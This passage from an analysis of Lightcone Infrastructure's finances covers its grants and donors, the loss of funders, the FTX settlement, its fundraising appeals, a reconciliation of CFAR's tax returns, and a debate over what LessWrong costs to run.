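| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $4,500,000 | probably CFAR | Lightcone |
| First half of 2023 | SFF | $1,733,000 | CFAR | Lightcone |
| 2023 | Vitalik Buterin | $1,000,000 | probably CFAR | Lightcone |
| 2023 | Jed McCaleb | $1,000,000 | probably CFAR | Lightcone |
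| 2023 | Scott Alexander | $100,000 | probably CFAR | Lightcone |
| 2023 | Patrick LaVictoire | $50,000 | probably CFAR | Lightcone |
| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $2,960,000 | probably CFAR | Lightcone |
| 2024 | SFF | reportedly $513,500 (unconfirmed) | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone |
| Late 2024 | Drethelin (a username) | $150,000 | probably Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone |
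| 2025 | SFF | $1,311,000, including a $500,000 matching pledge | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone |
| 2025 | EA Infrastructure Fund | undisclosed | probably Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | Lightcone |
| 2025 | SFF | $371,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | **Passed through** to AI Lab Watch |
| 2025 | SFF | $338,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | **Passed through** to Missing Measures |
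| 2025 | SFF | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | **Passed through** to John Wentworth's research |
| 2025 | SFF | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | **Passed through** to David Lorell's research |
| 2026 | SFF | $100,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. | **Passed through** to GD Research |

The named gifts for 2023 add up to $6.8 million, about three-quarters of CFAR's revenue that year. This assumes that CFAR recorded Open Philanthropy's two-year award in full when it was promised, as accrual accounting usually requires. In 2024, CFAR and the new charity together reported $4.6 million in contributions, and the named gifts account for only a small part of that.

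If Drethelin gave the $150,000 directly to the new charity before the end of 2024, the gift belonged in the "disqualified persons" entry on that year's return, though it would not explain the entry's exact amount.

In 2025, SFF recommended $1,197,000 for four projects sponsored by Lightcone, nearly as much as it recommended for Lightcone itself. Habryka put donations for sponsored projects at around $1 million that year and said that Lightcone charges no fee, whereas other sponsors usually charge 6% to 12%. This money will increase the donations reported on the charity's 2025 return, although Lightcone cannot spend it on LessWrong or Lighthaven. Donations to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaking fund that became a Lightcone programme in 2025, could have the same effect.

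### Why funding shrank

Habryka wrote in late 2024 that Lightcone had gone from an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million one. It had lost two of its three main funders. The FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had collapsed with the exchange, and Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone.

According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects with almost any involvement in "rationality community building" and was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. He argued that this had nothing to do with cost-effectiveness, since most of Open Philanthropy's AI-safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

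Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on Lightcone's grants, partly backed him up. Rose thought LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for AI safety. But he said that Good Ventures' exit came before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and that he wasn't sure what it would have decided.

Open Philanthropy had also begun to pull back earlier. Of its October 2023 award, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy published no reason for the exit grant, which could equally reflect a judgement that the other work was less valuable or a worry about reputation.

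That left the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where about half of the grant recommenders have had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application, often because they are friends with its staff. According to SFF, Moskovitz has since joined Tallinn as a funder in its 2026 round, but the $100,000 for GD Research came from Tallinn alone.

### The FTX settlement

A bankrupt company's estate can sue to recover gifts that the company made while it was insolvent, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. Habryka says that Lightcone settled with the FTX estate for $1.7 million. He says this was around half of what FTX had given, and that legal fees came to another 15%, which implies about $3.4 million in grants and $500,000 in fees.

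Protos reported that FTX was pursuing $5 million. If that included the $1 million hotel deposit, the remaining difference is about $600,000, some of which could be due to rounding in his "around half".

Tallinn and SFC (SFF's parent organisation) provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. Until they have recovered $1.29 million, Tallinn pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone, and the other half counts towards the advance. SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before this arrangement ended. Habryka says Tallinn thought $1.29 million was a fairer amount to recover than the full $1.7 million.

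SFF's published figures therefore probably overstate what Lightcone receives. SFF lists its 2025 matching pledge at 25 cents per dollar of outside donations, but Habryka told donors that the real rate was 12.5 cents because of the halving. Halving the $500,000 pledge would make the maximum match $250,000, but Habryka gave it as $325,000. SFF warns that details of its recommendations may change after publication, which could account for the difference.

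The settlement terms given here come only from Habryka. A bankrupt estate normally needs court approval to settle a claim, so the docket for case 22-11068 is the place to check them.

### The public appeals

Habryka asked for $1 million on Manifund in 2024 to help launch the new charity, and raised $82,005 there. In his main appeal, at the end of the year, he asked LessWrong's readers for $3 million. He said the first million would keep Lightcone running until May 2025, the second until November, and the third until the end of that year.

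Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank when he published the appeal. By 31 December, the new charity alone had $648,048 in cash. Donations in the last weeks of the year probably explain much of the increase, though the two figures may not cover the same accounts.

The appeal raised just over $2 million from about 600 donors, not enough to cover both interest payments due in 2025. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in the middle of that year made up the shortfall, so Lightcone did not have to borrow against the neighbouring property. A year earlier, Habryka had written that Lightcone had never applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund because he helped run a sister fund. He did not expect a second grant from the fund because its leadership was changing.

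In December 2025, with less than a month's expenses in the bank, Lightcone appealed again. Habryka set out what different totals would mean:

- Below $1.4 million, he expected Lightcone to shut down and start selling Lighthaven. He would find a home for LessWrong's existing content, but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget.
- At $1.4 million, Lightcone would survive by mortgaging the neighbouring property, at a cost of about $70,000 a year in interest and perhaps $30,000 to $50,000 in lost venue income.
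- About $2 million would keep everything running as before.
- The target was $3 million, which would also pay for new projects and some reserves.

By June 2026, the appeal had raised $1,457,155 on Every.org, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page. This is just above the shutdown line but probably not the full total, because Lightcone also accepted gifts by other routes, including large cryptocurrency donations and gifts through a German charity. The SFF match would have added more. It is unclear whether the appeal reached $2 million.

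According to a comment on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2025 post, one person who had given $100,000 the previous year decided not to give again, partly because they were unenthusiastic about Lightcone's new projects. Another commenter asked whether wealthy Anthropic employees might soon cover most of the budget. Habryka replied that he would not want more than about 40% of Lightcone's funding to come from leading AI companies or their current staff, because they might coordinate to withdraw it if Lightcone disagreed with them. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent.

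### Reconciling the 2024 figures

Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. reported spending $818,217 in 2024, much less than the roughly $3 million a year that Habryka describes, because CFAR was still paying most of the staff and the campus's costs. But adding CFAR's spending on the Lightcone project brings the total to about three times his figure.

Two payments need to come out of that total to avoid counting them twice. One is the new charity's $158,765 grant to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, since CFAR's return appears to include the LLC's costs. The other is any staff time that CFAR billed to the new charity, at most about $133,000. In millions of dollars:

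8.66 + 0.82 − 0.16 − 0.13 = 9.19

Habryka's figure is lower partly because he subtracts the venue's revenue. Lighthaven cost $2.6 million in 2024, including interest. His Manifund budget includes another $1.8 million for LessWrong, its staff and overheads. The total is $4.4 million, or $2.6 million after subtracting the venue's $1.8 million in revenue. The postponed interest payment needs no adjustment, because both Habryka and CFAR counted the interest as a 2024 cost.

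The table shows a possible breakdown of the $9.2 million. The Manifund budget was a forecast for the coming year, so the second line is only an estimate of what Lightcone spent in 2024.

| Cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's running costs and interest | 2.6 |
| LessWrong, other staff and overheads | 1.8 |
| Depreciation | 0.9 |
| FTX settlement | 1.7 |
| FTX legal fees, at most | 0.5 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |
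| **Total** | **9.2** |

The FTX lines are the least certain. CFAR may have recorded the settlement outside the Lightcone project, or Tallinn and SFC may have paid the estate directly. CFAR is unlikely to have recorded the whole settlement in 2023, because its liabilities other than secured debt were only $1.73 million at the end of that year, and at least $161,250 of that was deferred revenue. Some of the legal fees probably belong to 2023, when Habryka says he spent most of his energy on the legal defence. If none of the FTX costs are in the 2024 total, the unexplained amount rises to $3.9 million.

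Much of the remainder could be money for other people's projects, since Habryka's team had sponsored several through CFAR. The team also ran Lightspeed Grants, which gave out about $8 million, but it is unclear whether any of that money went through CFAR.

If the breakdown above is right, CFAR's returns roughly match Habryka's account of how much Lightcone shrank. Total spending on the project hardly fell between 2022 and 2024, but CFAR owned the hotel for only eight weeks of 2022. By that breakdown, the campus and the FTX case cost about $5.7 million in 2024, which leaves about $3.5 million for everything else, compared with close to $9 million in 2022.

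CFAR's expenses also exceeded its revenue by $3.8 million in 2024, though it did not necessarily lose that much cash. Depreciation, a non-cash expense, accounts for $0.9 million of the deficit, and CFAR may have been spending Open Philanthropy grants it had already counted as income in 2022 and 2023.

### How Lightcone reached $3.1 million in 2025

For 2025, Habryka reported that Lightcone used $3.1 million in donations:

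- $0.4 million for Lighthaven's shortfall
- $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects
- $1 million for the interest payment postponed from 2024

He wrote that this almost exactly matched the donations Lightcone received over the year. Since the public appeal had raised just over $2 million, about $1 million must have come from other gifts, including the SFF and EA Infrastructure Fund grants.

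The 2025 returns should look quite different. Lightcone paid $6.3 million before subtracting venue revenue: $3.6 million for Lighthaven, $1.7 million for other projects and $1 million in postponed interest. Under accrual accounting, the interest belongs to 2024. Removing it and adding about $0.9 million of depreciation gives expenses of roughly $6.2 million, before any spending by sponsored projects. CFAR and the new charity may split this between them, so neither return will necessarily be close to $3.1 million.

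In a footnote, Habryka gave different dates for the postponement, from 2023 to 2024. This is probably a slip, because he then linked it to the appeal for two payments in 2025. But if there was also an earlier postponement, it would explain the fall in CFAR's secured debt during 2024.

Some of Lightcone's income also came from customers outside the venue business. The AI Futures Project paid about $100,000 for work on *AI 2027*, which Habryka said was less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the work. *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party, paid a market rate for its website. These fees should appear as program service revenue for 2025. The charity reported only $5,000 of such revenue for 2024.

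### Whether LessWrong needs to cost this much

Mikhail Samin, a former donor, argues that LessWrong could cost far less to run than Lightcone spends. He thinks a cheaper team could keep the site online, moderate it and add features, with help from volunteers and perhaps from engineers in countries with lower salaries, though he does not hold this view strongly. His main objection is to Lighthaven, which hosted an event where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. He worries that donors are subsidising a venue that would rent to AI companies.

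Habryka replied to Samin that Lighthaven, the venue, chooses clients for the good they do and charges more, potentially much more, for events he considers harmful. Samin pointed out that in 2024 Habryka had mentioned only a fair price and "maybe somewhat more as a tax". Habryka denied that the policy had changed.

Another commenter claimed that a site of LessWrong's size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of the money. Habryka replied that he knew of no comparable platform that cheap. He agreed that an off-the-shelf forum with little moderation would cost much less, but thought it would not produce the same research or influence.

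The disagreement is mostly about staff. Habryka's Manifund budget has $1.3 million for LessWrong's core staff and only $100,000 for hosting and software, so Samin is right that keeping the site online is cheap. Habryka estimates that advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, which would not cover the staff.

Habryka expects that LessWrong would die slowly, within three or four years, if development slowed sharply. His evidence is the original site, which he says declined even though it had moderators and people fixing bugs. But on Manifund he also blamed that decline on a lack of dedicated moderation staff, so the original site is a poor test of Samin's proposal, which would keep the moderators.

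In 2024, Habryka also argued that even deep staff cuts would reduce Lightcone's spending by only about 20%, largely because two interest payments were due in 2025. The argument is weaker for 2026, when only one payment is due and the venue covers most of its own costs.

Rose's view of LessWrong's funding lends some support to Samin's argument. Rose guessed that the benefit of each extra dollar falls off perhaps three to ten times more steeply at LessWrong than at many other organisations he funds, though he called the numbers "very made-up". The 2025 rewrite of LessWrong's software, an example of optional spending, took about eight months of staff time, or roughly $155,000 at the average salary in Lightcone's budget. Habryka thinks the rewrite made the site faster and easier for AI coding tools to work on, but he acknowledged that his staff disagreed about whether to do it.
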